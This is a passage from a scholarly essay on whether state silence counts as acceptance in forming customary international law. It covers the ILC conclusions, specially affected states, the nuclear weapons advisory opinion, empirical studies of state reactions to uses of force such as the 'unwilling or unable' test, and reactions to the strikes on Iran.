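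The need for finality also differs. In 1962 the Court stressed that countries draw frontiers to achieve stability, and that a border would be precarious if either side could reopen it whenever someone found an error. That is a good reason to hold a state to its silence about a map. But when a claim departs from an established customary rule, stability is a reason to keep the old rule. Azaria's two goals, predictability and legal development, then conflict, and the case for presuming acceptance from silence is weaker.

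Many of the silences that courts have interpreted were those of colonial powers dealing with one another. Gabon lost its claim to the islets largely because of what French officials had written, or failed to write, before Gabon existed as a state. Judge Yusuf agreed with the result but objected to the International Court of Justice's reliance on a colonial power's continued display of authority over occupied African territory. According to the Court's summary of his opinion, relying on such concepts tends to legitimise colonial law. A lawyer who applies these cases to modern custom should at least ask whether the silent state was free to speak for itself.

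The questions about the claim, the silent state's knowledge and interests, the time it had to respond, and its reasons for staying silent still apply. The answers will usually be less conclusive than in a dispute between neighbours.

### Three governments' objections

Some governments thought that Conclusion 10(3) made it too easy to infer acceptance from silence. In comments published by the International Law Commission in 2018, the United States said that most state behaviour has nothing to do with international law, so a failure to act rarely shows what a state thinks the law is. It proposed adding a condition that the state must have chosen not to react "out of a sense of legal obligation". It also wanted the commentary to specify that a practice calls for a reaction only if it affects a state's interests so much, or in such circumstances, that the state's silence is evidence of its legal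 position.

The first proposal addresses the right problem but is badly worded. An onlooker who thinks A's break-in was lawful has no legal duty to keep quiet about it. Read literally, the US wording would require the onlooker to have felt obliged to be silent, which would almost never be true. The United States said elsewhere in its comments that "a sense of legal obligation" can include a sense of legal right. On that reading, the onlooker must have stayed silent because it believed A was entitled to act. This is the right test, but silence does not show whether it is met, so the rule would need the kind of evidence it was meant to replace. The second proposal is circular, because it defines the circumstances in which silence is evidence as those in which silence is evidence.

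Israel went further, arguing that opinio juris is a state's actual belief and that the state must express it actively. A failure to react could count only with additional evidence that it came from a sense of customary obligation. Israel suggested that the Commission could otherwise leave the subject out. This is a strict form of voluntarist theory. It would protect states from being misread, but it would also let a government watch a practice develop for decades, benefit from it, and then deny that it had ever taken a view.

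The Czech Republic's objection was more limited. Apart from its point about existing rules, it wanted the Commission to distinguish states with a direct interest in a practice, which understand the legal significance of staying silent, from states that say nothing because they lack capacity, interest or political will.

The final United Nations commentary addresses some of these points. The Commission explained that toleration is evidence of opinio juris when it represents concurrence in the practice. It said that a reaction is called for when, for example, the practice affects the silent state's rights or interests, usually unfavourably. This largely meets the Czech concern about uninterested states, although a footnote adds that some practices may affect all or virtually all states. The commentary also allows for other explanations of silence, as the Netherlands had requested.

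The central US and Israeli objection remains. The Commission agreed that silence must reflect a legal view, but it did not require separate proof of one. Once the conditions are met, a state that stayed silent for political reasons will in practice have to convince others that it did. The commentary does not specify what makes such an explanation credible, or whether a state can offer it years later. This burden is reasonable in a two-party dispute, because the other state may have relied on the silence. But with general custom, often nobody has relied on any particular state's silence, so lawyers should accept a political explanation more readily than the ICJ has in territorial cases.

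### When silence means opposition

Silence can also count as a refusal. Kopela gives the example of the *Asylum* case, in which the ICJ treated Peru's failure to ratify the 1933 and 1939 regional conventions on political asylum as a sign that Peru rejected their rules. The example is not a strong one, because governments leave treaties unratified for many reasons, including a lack of parliamentary time.

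The ICJ has also used silence to decide whether it can hear a case. It usually needs a dispute between the parties, and a state can try to avoid one by never answering the other side's complaint. In *Georgia v. Russia* (2011), the Court said that it may infer a dispute from a state's failure to respond to a claim when a response was called for. Azaria describes this as silence with the legal meaning of "positive opposition". If state B formally accuses state A of breaking international law by entering its computers, and A does not reply, a court may conclude that A rejects the accusation. But if A had claimed a right to enter and B had not replied, the court might eventually conclude that B agreed.

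## Whose reactions count

After most incidents, including the 2018 strikes on Syria, some governments state a view of the law, but many more do not. Customary law requires no fixed number of states, so a lawyer has to judge whether the states that follow or accept a practice are numerous and varied enough, and whether they include those with the most at stake.

### The North Sea standard

The usual authority is *North Sea Continental Shelf*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1969. West Germany had to divide the seabed with Denmark and the Netherlands, its neighbours on either side. The two neighbours wanted equidistance, which puts the boundary equally far from the nearest points of each country's coast. Germany's North Sea coast bends inwards, so this method would have left it a small share. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf made equidistance the fallback method,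 but Germany had not ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had become custom and bound Germany anyway.

The Court disagreed. It accepted that a treaty rule can become custom within a short time, but only if state practice, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected", was extensive and virtually uniform and showed that states recognised a legal rule. Landlocked states have no continental shelf to divide, so their support counted for little. *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (Kevin Jon Heller, 2018) points out that seven of the 39 states that had ratified the convention were landlocked, among them Nepal and Switzerland. The other 32 were coastal states, out of 104 by Judge Manfred Lachs's count. The Court also found that the boundaries Denmark and the Netherlands cited were a very small proportion of those that states might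 need to draw worldwide.

Lachs dissented. He thought counting the states involved had to be accompanied by a "spectral analysis" to see whether they came from every continent and from different political, economic and legal systems. In his view, the convention had enough support to bind Germany.

Conclusion 8, which draws on the 1969 judgment, requires practice to be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". According to the United Nations commentary, how much practice is sufficient depends on the subject. Every state exchanges diplomats, so a rule about diplomats needs practice from many states, while less may be enough for a matter that rarely arises.

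For opinio juris, the Commission looked for "broad and representative acceptance, together with no or little objection". Protest counts for more than silence under this standard. Silence from a hundred governments shows acceptance only so far as it meets the conditions for acquiescence, but a dozen clear objections from several regions are hard to describe as "little objection".

### More weight for some states

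In 2014 Michael Wood proposed including a provision on specially affected states in the International Law Commission's conclusions. It was removed during drafting, and Heller records that the United States complained about the removal that year. The Commission's 2016 draft commentary called these states' participation "an important factor" but used the term "specially affected" only in a footnote. Four governments asked for more in comments the Commission collected in 2018.

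The United States wanted Conclusion 8 itself to require practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, "including among States whose interests are specially affected". It argued that the states most involved in an activity were likely to have practice of much greater quantity and quality. Israel and the Netherlands went further and wanted the conclusions to make these states' practice and legal views indispensable, and to give them greater weight than other states'. Israel added that if specially affected states had no practice supporting a supposed rule, this was evidence against it.

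China asked for "fuller consideration" of specially affected states but described them differently. Any country could qualify, "whether it be big or small, rich or poor", if it had a concrete interest in the subject and actual influence over the formation of the rules. The influence requirement makes this description much less inclusive than it sounds, because a poor country can have a vital interest in a rule but no influence over it.

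The Commission gave these governments part of what they wanted. In the final United Nations commentary, it called the participation of specially affected states "an indispensable factor" and used the term in the main text. But Conclusion 8 still does not mention them, and the Commission did not say that their practice outweighs anyone else's. It also added that the term "should not be taken to refer to the relative power of States". Its examples pair states with opposing interests, so a rule on foreign investment requires looking at both the countries that export capital and those that receive it.

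The argument continued. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2018), Brazil told the General Assembly's legal committee that October that the notion was "highly controversial". The Czech delegate said that states disagreed about it, so the text represented the Commission's own analysis.

There is a reasonable case for giving some states more weight. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Headcounts* presents it for the law of war, where critics led by the United States object to treating armies that rarely fight as equal to armies that fight regularly. It warns that a simple count can produce a formal majority while hiding whether the states most exposed to a rule accept it. An army with long experience leaves more evidence of what works in battle, but it does not follow that its government has more authority to decide what the law is. Akehurst, whom Heller quotes, wrote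 in the 1970s that some states influence custom more because their practice is more frequent or better publicised, "not because it is intrinsically more important".

The US position was also hard to reconcile with another of its comments to the International Law Commission. The draft of Conclusion 7 would have allowed a state's practice to be given less weight if it was inconsistent, and the United States objected that this seemed contrary to the sovereign equality of states. The United States could answer that experienced states have more practice to count, but sovereign equality is also the main argument against giving their views extra weight.

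### Makers and those exposed

Whether a ban on a dangerous technology becomes customary law can depend on which states qualify as specially affected. If only the states that make or possess the technology qualify, their refusal may be enough to stop a ban. If the states that the technology could harm also qualify, they may outnumber the makers.

Heller distinguishes two ways a state can be specially affected, by engaging in a practice and by suffering its effects. Turkey, for example, is specially affected by refugee law because it processes so many refugees, and by the law of war because wars in neighboring countries send refugees across its border. The US government has concentrated on practice. In 1995 it told the International Court of Justice that the nuclear-weapon states were "most specially affected" by a rule on nuclear weapons. Britain added the countries where such weapons were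 stationed, which enlarged the group of likely objectors.

*Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* concludes that a coherent version of the doctrine would give states of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, significant power over custom. Many of the countries that receive refugees, suffer invasions or lose land to the sea are poor, and if effects count, they are specially affected by the rules on asylum, force and the climate. Heller was blunter in the abstract of an earlier draft, which he announced in Opinio Juris' *New Essay* (2017). He called the US approach "fatally flawed" and predicted that the United States and its peers would never accept the Global South having that power.

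Deciding which states are specially affected is harder for new technologies, because a rule may start to form before anyone has been harmed. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which published a study of customary humanitarian law in 2005, treated states that were developing blinding laser weapons as specially affected by a rule on them. Heller notes that no state qualified by having suffered the weapons' effects, because nobody had yet used them in combat. On that approach, only the developers count as specially affected during the years when a ban would be easiest to agree. A Dutch statement to the General Assembly in 2014 made the better suggestion of including both states with modern weapons technology and states without it "who may face the risk" of an enemy using it. Risk is a sensible test, and it fits the Commission's wording, which covers states "most likely to be concerned"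 with a rule. The same test would work for an engineered virus or an AI system that only a few countries can build.

If the possible harm is large enough, though, every state is at risk. Two ICJ judges, Christopher Weeramantry and Mohamed Shahabuddeen, made this point about nuclear weapons. Shahabuddeen wrote that where a weapon could destroy all states, what matters is "the consequences of its use", not who owns it. Every state is then specially affected, so the states that make the technology lose any special status the category might have given them. They can still object like any other state, and in the nuclear weapons case their objections were enough to prevent a customary ban.

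### Nuclear weapons

In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court gave its advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, in July 1996.

States that wanted a ban pointed out that nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945, and argued that this consistent restraint had become custom. The nuclear states replied that they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence, and had held back only because no occasion had arisen. France met the same problem in the *Lotus* case, where the Permanent Court held that abstention counts as custom only if states abstain from a sense of duty. The International Court of Justice noted that states were deeply divided over whether fifty years of non-use expressed a legal conviction, so it could not find that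 one existed.

The other main evidence was a series of General Assembly resolutions. In 1961 the Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons contrary to international law, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, and it returned to the subject many times. The Court accepted that such resolutions can be evidence of opinio juris. But many states had voted against these resolutions or abstained, so they showed deep concern without establishing that the weapons were already illegal. The Court also noted that the 1961 resolution applied general rules of war to nuclear weapons, when the Assembly could have cited a specific ban if one had existed.

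The International Court of Justice wrote of a "nascent opinio juris" against nuclear weapons, but found that "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" was holding it back. Deterrence means threatening nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack, so a state must show that it is willing to do what the ban would forbid. The Court held, by eleven votes to three, that neither custom nor treaty law contained a comprehensive ban. It added, on the president's casting vote, that using the weapons would generally violate humanitarian law, but that it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

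The United States had argued that custom "could not be created over the objection of the nuclear weapon States". The Court did not adopt this argument or mention specially affected states. Heller considers whether the Court's remark about deterrence alludes to them, and concludes that its precise meaning cannot be established. The opinion is therefore poor authority for a nuclear veto. The division among states would explain the result even if every government counted equally. Only four states had nuclear weapons in 1961, so at least 16 of the 20 votes against that year's resolution came from states that had none, many of them US allies.

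The nuclear states still had advantages over their critics. They only had to keep the reason for their restraint in doubt, not convince others that using the weapons was lawful. They did this by deploying the weapons, publishing doctrines for their use and voting against the resolutions. Judge Stephen Schwebel, an American who dissented in part, regarded fifty years of manufacture and deployment as practice against a ban, because deployment carries a threat of possible use. States without the weapons had no comparable practice. They could vote and make speeches, but the fact that they had not used weapons they did not have was no evidence of a ban.

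Judge Shi Jiuyong of China objected that the states relying on deterrence were far from a large proportion of the world's states, and that giving their practice undue emphasis would violate sovereign equality. His objection is strong in principle but weaker on the evidence, because a court looking for a general conviction that a weapon is illegal can hardly disregard the governments that hold it ready for use. Those governments have also acted consistently. *'All Options Are on the Table'* (Cormier and Hood, 2026) describes threats ranging from the Soviet Union's specific ones during the 1956 Suez crisis to less explicit ones, such as the 2018 exchange between the United States and North Korea over the size of their "nuclear buttons".

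### When objectors lose

Capable states do not always succeed in creating or blocking a rule. According to *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018), the 1969 wording implies that acceptance by specially affected states is necessary for a rule but not sufficient, and it leaves open how many of them must object to prevent one. One commentator the paper discusses thinks that several objectors can stop a rule but a single one does not necessarily have a veto. Heller treats specially affected states as equals and uses a majority of them as the threshold.

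At the 1995 nuclear hearings, Samoa gave the best argument against letting specially affected states veto a rule. It pointed out that South Africa surely considered itself the state most specially affected by a ban on apartheid, but "the world did not wait for its acquiescence". If a ban required the consent of every state engaged in the practice, the worst practices would be the hardest to prohibit.

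Weaker states have also overcome objections from stronger ones in the law of the sea. A coastal state now controls the fish and minerals in its exclusive economic zone, which extends out to 200 nautical miles. The major maritime powers at first opposed this arrangement, as they had opposed the claims of Chile, Peru and Ecuador after the Second World War. In 1974 an ICJ judge, Sture Petrén, thought that constant protests from the states whose interests were threatened were enough to prevent a customary right to exclusive fishing beyond twelve miles. By 1985 the Court was treating the economic zone as customary law.

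Maritime zones differ from nuclear weapons partly in who could act. A country with a few patrol boats could declare a zone, license foreign trawlers and arrest those that fished without permission, and all of this counted as state practice. The maritime powers also had long coasts and stood to gain zones of their own. When only a few states possess a technology, other states can't build up a ban on it through their own conduct, and the possessors give something up by accepting the ban.

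Mining the deep seabed, beyond any country's continental shelf, was closer to the nuclear case. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, claimed that under customary law the minerals there were already the common heritage of mankind and states could not mine them unilaterally. Writers cited by Heller replied that there was no consensus on this principle among the specially affected states. Agreement among the capable states can help a rule become law. An American restatement of foreign relations law suggested that the General Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space might have become law even without the treaty that followed, because every state had approved it, "including the principal 'space powers'".

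### Duties owed to everyone

Some rules, such as the bans on aggression and genocide, protect an interest of all states. They create obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to every other state and not only to the victim. If state A invades state B, state C on another continent is legally entitled to demand that A stop. This raises the question of whether C's silence counts as acceptance of A's excuse for the invasion.

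The ILC's Conclusions do not settle this, because they expressly leave out questions about such obligations. Azaria explains why one might think C has to speak. A state is expected to react when a claim affects its rights, and a claim to a new exception from the ban on force affects a right of every UN member.

She gives two reasons against expecting all of them to react. First, C's right to hold A responsible is discretionary, so C should not have to use it to avoid being taken to agree. Second, states created these obligations to protect common interests. If every silent government counted as accepting a new exception, an aggressor could cite more than a hundred silences after each war, and these obligations would be easier to erode than ordinary rules between two states.

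The argument from purpose is more convincing. The argument from discretion is weaker than it seems, because a directly injured state is also free not to pursue its claim, yet its silence can still count against it.

Azaria would therefore look for a further connection between a particular state and the incident. The state may be in the same region as the victim or the attacker. It may sit on the Security Council, whose members have what she calls a non-legal duty to assess justifications for force and give their views. Or it may have asked to take part in a Council debate, in which case she would expect it to oppose a new justification it did not want. The government legal advisers she surveyed disagreed about whether a third state is expected to react, and some did not know whether their own state was.

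On this approach, an assessor can infer little from C's silence. A new exception to a rule of this kind will therefore need open support from many states, which seems fair because the rule protects all of them.

### States that cannot answer everything

According to the United Nations summary of the General Assembly legal committee's discussion of the Conclusions, Portugal warned that treating a failure to react as acceptance might place "an excessive burden" on states without the means to respond, and could unintentionally create inequality between rich and poor states. Brazil made the same point about silence in treaty interpretation. It said that states had such different resources for legal analysis that they could not bear the burden of reacting equally, and that they might also have legitimate political reasons to wait or say nothing.

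Mauritius described how hard it is for a small delegation to keep up with the Commission's annual report. The report usually came out in mid-September, when diplomats were already preparing for the Assembly's high-level meetings. It was bulky and, in the delegate's words, full of "arcane language". A mission that struggles to read one report from a UN body is unlikely to track every new legal argument about cyber operations or drone strikes.

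Requiring a state to have been in a position to react helps a little, as does Azaria's refusal to expect a reaction from every state. Concentrating on specially affected states also helps, because it excuses governments with no stake, but it does nothing for a poor country directly exposed to harm. Such a country has the strongest reason to protest but may have only three people in its legal department. An assessor should allow it more time and give its late or brief objection more weight than the same objection from a large foreign ministry.

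Surveys of reactions are also likely to exaggerate how often poor states say nothing. Two scholars quoted by Heller observe that researchers find documents from Western governments more easily. Sudan's delegate told the legal committee that differences in resources, language and internet access complicated the search for evidence.

Joint statements make it easier for states to speak out, but their legal effect is limited when many states disagree. The large majority that voted for the nuclear resolutions could not establish that a ban was already law while a substantial minority voted against them.

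### The critique from the Global South

Some scholars think a shortage of lawyers is only part of the problem. B. S. Chimni (2018), an Indian professor of international law, argues that custom developed together with European capitalism from the nineteenth century on and still serves the interests of global capitalism. He says the usual distinction between custom's formal sources and its material sources (the social and economic conditions behind it) hides this connection. He proposes a "postmodern" conception of custom that would contribute to the global common good.

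Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, explains that in theory every state's practice counts. Chimni objects to the doctrine of specially affected states, arguing that powerful states can declare themselves specially affected and so reduce the weight given to other states' practice. He sees the doctrine, like the persistent objector rule, as a tool that mainly serves rich countries.

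Sulaiman accepts much of the history but thinks the doctrine can also serve less powerful states. He notes that the Court introduced it in 1969 although neither Germany nor its opponents had argued for it. The Court looked at which states had continental shelves to divide, not at how powerful they were. States and organisations from the Global South have since used the doctrine. In the proceedings on the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent, the African Union argued that former colonies were specially affected by the rules on decolonisation. Pakistan relied on that argument in the recent ICJ proceedings on climate change, and maintained that "specially affected" did not refer only to powerful states.

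The point about origins does not rebut Chimni's complaint, which is about how powerful states use the doctrine. The United States and Britain did use it in 1995 to defend their nuclear weapons. The newer examples are better evidence, although they show only that states can make the argument. Sulaiman acknowledges that the Court's climate opinion did not refer directly to the 1969 judgment, and that the Global South is not a single bloc and includes states with hegemonic ambitions of their own.

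Chimni's diagnosis is more persuasive than his remedy, which is for lawyers to rely less on what states do and more on a common good. Somebody would still have to decide what that good required, and large states could have more lawyers arguing over it. Sulaiman's practical suggestions are more modest. He wants developing countries to speak together through bodies such as the Group of 77, and to write their own laws on new technologies, including AI, instead of copying Northern models that ignore local conditions. National laws count as state practice, and states can pass them without waiting for an incident to protest.

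A broader doctrine of specially affected states would have a drawback for the states it is meant to help. Writers from Lauterpacht onwards have expected protest above all from the states most directly concerned. If a country establishes that a technology specially affects it, its objections will be harder to ignore, but other governments will also have more reason to ask why it did not object to the last incident.

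## What studies of states' reactions have found

Lawyers sometimes assert, without showing how they checked, that no state objected to an act. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have gone through letters, debates and ministers' statements to find out which states responded. They define silence differently, and in the best-known dispute the same record supports opposite conclusions.

### Four hundred letters about self-defence

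*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), from a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, examines how lawyers use silence in arguments about when states may use force. The same authors' summary for a wider audience, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), defines silence as "a lack of a publicly discernible response" to a stated legal position or to conduct that reflects one.

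Under this broad definition, a government is silent even if it protested in a private note or never heard of the act. The definition also covers reactions to conduct that came with no explicit legal claim, which Azaria would not treat as calling for an answer. It is useful for collecting cases, but a silence that meets it falls well short of acquiescence.

The study comes with a catalogue of letters in which UN members told the Security Council that they had acted in self-defence. Lewis and colleagues, with research assistants, found more than 400 such letters from 24 October 1945 to 31 December 2018. Users can search the catalogue by state, date and kind of alleged attacker, such as an armed group.

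Four hundred letters in 73 years averages five or six a year, few enough for most foreign ministries to at least read. But according to Lewis and colleagues, UN members apparently do not receive the letters routinely, so some governments fail to answer a claim because they have never seen it. Lewis and colleagues wanted the UN to tell all members directly and systematically about the letters and any replies. In 2019, a General Assembly committee on the Charter was already debating a proposal on the subject.

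The catalogue lists claims, so it omits any use of force that the acting state never reported. It shows how many occasions states had to respond, but researchers must look for the replies to find out how many occasions drew no response.

The study's main conclusion is that there is "no quantum of silence that has clear doctrinal force", meaning that no particular number of silent states or years of silence is enough to change the law. Lewis and colleagues accept that some forms of "qualified silence" may have legal effects, but think lawyers should not presume those effects lightly.

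They also found that scholars have cited silence in connection with at least eleven sets of military operations, from Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda to the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Syria from 2014. More often than not, the scholars cited it in support of a wider right to use force. A lawyer could equally cite silence against the wider right, by pointing out that hardly any government had endorsed it. But somebody arguing for a new exception to the ban on force usually has few endorsements to cite, so silence is the easiest substitute.

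### Looking for protests in more places

Targeted killing means deliberately killing a chosen person who is not in custody, often with a drone. Some writers had argued that other states accepted the practice, since they rarely protested against it. Elisabeth Schweiger tested this argument in *'Targeted Killing' and the Lack of Acquiescence* (2019). She went through more than 900 debates in the UN Security Council and the UN Human Rights Council, and concluded that states had not acquiesced.

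Her choice of material matters as much as the number. A researcher who checks only what governments said in the week after a strike will miss a delegate who condemns the practice months later in a debate on human rights. Many states that do not sit on the Security Council also speak at the Human Rights Council. Such a general objection is weak evidence of a state's view of any particular strike, but it is relevant to general custom, which concerns the practice.

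The method is limited because public debates leave out private protests and statements that governments make only at home, and because not every criticism voiced in them is a legal objection. The study is still strong evidence against the claim that the world stayed silent, because finding enough clear objections disproves that claim.

### "Unwilling or unable"

Researchers have argued most about numbers in the dispute over strikes on armed groups in another country without its consent. States could not settle this dispute at Mexico's 2021 meeting. Supporters of such strikes apply an "unwilling or unable" test, under which a state may strike if the host government will not or cannot stop the group's attacks.

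Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, wrote an influential article on the "unwilling or unable" test before ISIS existed. She acknowledged that she had found no state that clearly said it followed the test because the law required it. After the United States and others began bombing ISIS in Syria in 2014, she argued that the test was becoming less controversial. A critic replied in *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the "Unwilling or Unable" Test?* (Opinio Juris, 2014) that states' reactions did not support this.

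Opinio Juris' *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (February 2015) counted two states that officially endorsed the test, the United States and the United Kingdom. It criticised Deeks for counting Jordan, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq as supporters merely because they had attacked ISIS in Syria. The blog's *A “Broad Consensus” — of Between Two and Four States* (September 2015) still put the number at no more than four.

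The best-known list, in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (Chachko and Deeks, 2016), has ten explicit supporters of the test. Chachko and Deeks searched for cases since 1945 in which states had used force against armed groups abroad without the host state's consent, and sorted the states by how they had justified it. They also included some government statements that were not about a particular incident.

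- Ten states had explicitly endorsed the test: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel.
- Belgium, Iran and South Africa had used a similar justification without the test's wording.
- Ten further entries were ambiguous, because the states had used force without a clear legal explanation or had relied on a different one. One entry covers the Gulf monarchies together with Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon, so the ten entries represent 19 states.
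- Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil and Mexico had objected.

Part of the growth in supporters since 2015 was real, as David Cameron, then the British prime minister, set out the argument in Parliament that November and Germany wrote to the Security Council in December. But Russia, Turkey and Israel had used force against armed groups abroad long before the blog counted two to four supporters. Whether these three states belong on the list depends on how one interprets their statements at the time.

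Chachko and Deeks disclosed their classification rules, which favour a high count of supporters. They classified each state by the closest it had come to accepting the test. A state that invoked the test once counts as an explicit supporter, even if it did not rely on it in comparable cases or criticised others for doing so. If a state had used force in similar circumstances and later criticised another state for it, they noted the criticism in the criticising state's entry but did not list that state among the objectors. This is a reasonable way to find every state that has endorsed the test, which was their aim, but it hides how consistently each state has endorsed it.

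The supporters also spoke to different audiences. The United States used the phrase "unwilling or unable" in its 2014 letter to the Security Council. Britain's letters on Syria did not mention the test, and Cameron endorsed it to Parliament. The Dutch position comes from answers to a parliamentary committee, and the Czech one from a defence ministry's reply to an academic questionnaire. All of these can show what a government thinks the law is, but another state would have had much less reason to notice and answer a reply to a questionnaire than a letter to the Security Council.

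### One list, four results

The list's four groups contain 38 states, so it omits 155 of the UN's 193 members. The number of states that accept the test depends mainly on how one counts those 155 and the ambiguous group.

| How one reads the list | States accepting | States objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Count only explicit endorsements | 10 | 6 |
| Add similar justifications | 13 | 6 |
| Add states that used force without a clear legal position | 32 | 6 |
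| Add every UN member not on the list | 187 | 6 |

Chachko and Deeks did not make the last two calculations, but people do reason this way. A reader commenting on the Opinio Juris post asked how many countries had explicitly rejected the test. If none had, or about as few as had endorsed it, the reader did not see why the majority's silence should count against the American and British position. The reply was that several states had rejected it.

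The number of objectors is just as unstable. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015) criticised an article favouring the test for ignoring the Arab League, an organisation of 22 states, as an inconvenient fact. Counting the League's position as an objection by each of its members would raise the number of objectors from six to 27. Ten of the added states are in Chachko and Deeks's ambiguous group, and several of them had bombed ISIS in Syria. It is hard to say whether the bombing or the League's statement is better evidence of their view.

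The second row of the table is the most defensible estimate of acceptance. The 19 ambiguous states acted, so their conduct counts as practice, but they did not clearly say why they thought it lawful. Adding the 155 states would require showing that each of them knew of a claim that called for a response, and nobody has shown this.

Thirteen states are also a narrow base for a general rule. None of the ten explicit supporters is in Africa, Latin America, or East or South Asia, and five of the six objectors are Latin American. This may have changed since 2016, as more governments took sides at Mexico's meeting. Counting the statements made there would be more informative than arguing about the states that have never stated a position.

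### Cyber operations

In the dispute over armed groups, the acting states tended to defend themselves in public, but in cyberspace often neither side says anything about the law. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany studied whether governments behaved as if they accepted the *Tallinn Manual*, a set of rules by independent experts on how international law applies to cyber operations. They examined eleven operations that took place after the first edition appeared in 2013.

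Efrony and Shany found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules. They also found that some states were more interested than others in making the law more certain. Perpetrators stayed silent or denied involvement. Victims often stayed silent too, or blamed a foreign government without saying which rule it had broken.

Eleven well-publicised cases cannot represent all cyber operations, most of which never become public. A state's silence is also poor evidence of whether it accepts the manual's rules. A victim might accept a rule in full and still prefer not to invoke it, because a government that calls an intrusion unlawful may come under pressure to respond.

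The most useful finding is that the two silences together neither create a new right nor reaffirm the old rule, so the law may be about as uncertain after eleven incidents as it was before. Both governments may prefer this uncertainty, which makes the case a good example of strategic silence.

### Asking the legal advisers

Researchers can also ask governments why they were silent. Azaria's State Silence project at University College London did this in its survey of legal advisers, and has separately counted how often the ICJ discusses silence.

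The project found that the share of the Court's decisions that considered silence rose from 20 percent in 1947–1949 to a peak of 89 percent in the 2000s, then fell slightly in the following decade. The first percentage means little, because the new Court had decided only a handful of cases. The figures also include decisions in which the judges refused to infer anything from silence. They therefore show that lawyers who appear before the Court now have to be ready to argue about silence, but not that judges have become more willing to treat it as consent.

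The advisers had experienced all eleven of the survey's non-legal reasons for silence. This matters to anyone counting states' reactions, because a single silence can have several causes and an outsider would usually not see them.

Courts have been reluctant to accept the kinds of reasons the advisers gave for silence. The judges may be right to be suspicious, since a state can easily invent an excuse decades later. A researcher who codes silence soon after an incident has less reason for suspicion and should take the advisers' answers more seriously than a court would.

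The results are weak evidence. The project chose the eleven reasons in advance, and the advisers who answered were volunteers. As lawyers, they may not know why a minister dropped a draft statement. The most serious gap is the missing Asian and Pacific group, because it has more than fifty members, including China, India, Japan and Indonesia. In March 2026 Azaria was still inviting others to take part.

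### The attacks on Iran

Governments recently had two chances to react to a large and legally doubtful use of force. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked Iran again and started a much longer war. Published surveys of the reactions rely more on selected quotations than on full counts, but they show the problems of coding in practice.

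In June 2025 several members of the Security Council condemned Israel's attack on Iran as a clear violation of the UN Charter, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). After the American strikes, Britain's representative told the Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" the threat from Iran's nuclear programme, and that Britain had not taken part. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes this statement as a way of avoiding judgement on whether the strikes were lawful.

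On 28 February 2026, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany announced that they had not participated in the US action against Iran and were in contact with their partners. Canada and Australia went further and supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. None of these governments made a legal argument. Dozens of governments had likewise supported the 2018 strikes on Syria without defending their legality.

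Many governments responded to Iran's retaliation but were quiet about the U.S.-Israeli strikes that came first. PBS's *World reacts as U.S.-Israeli attacks on Iran sprawl into regional war* describes states that condemned the retaliation but either did not comment directly on the original attack or said nothing about it. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and advocacy organisation, complained that few Council members had condemned the American and Israeli attack as they had condemned Iran's response.

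Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) criticises a Security Council resolution of 12 March that called Iran's strikes on Gulf states and Jordan a breach of international law but did not mention the continuing bombing of Iran. This omission is weak evidence of how Council members viewed the first attack, because the United States can veto any resolution and the Council could not have condemned the attack whatever the other fourteen members thought.

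### A forgiving reaction?

In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen sorted the early reactions to the attack on Iran. Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania supported the attack. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand supported its aims but did not judge its legality. Spain and later Italy rejected its legality, and France criticised it while blaming Iran for the wider escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both sides.

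Shany and Cohen called this reaction "relatively forgiving" and contrasted it with international lawyers' broad agreement that the attack was unlawful. They suggested some governments were treating the attack as "illegal but legitimate", or accepting that a state facing destruction may protect itself whatever the law says. They had reservations about both ideas.

Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton rejected this reading in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026). They argued that neither the United States nor Israel had proposed a rule that other states could also use. They thought the allies that stayed quiet or gave support were either too weak to confront the US president or too attracted by the prospect of a good outcome. They also thought most UN members still had an obvious interest in the ban on force, and that many had made this clear.

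Dannenbaum and Hamilton have the better argument about custom, because the American explanations were inconsistent and a silent government could not have accepted all of them at once. The US ambassador to the UN described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks, President Trump said that Iran was about to attack first, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio at one point suggested that the danger came from Iranian retaliation for an Israeli strike. Just Security notes that the White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

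Calling an act "illegal but legitimate" also works against any change in the law, because it concedes that the act broke the rule. Belgium's foreign minister came close to this position when he acknowledged that the operation did "not comply with the norms" but called it "justified for global security". His statement gave the operation political support while adding to the evidence for the existing ban. No government in the 2018 survey of reactions to the Syria strikes had done both so openly.

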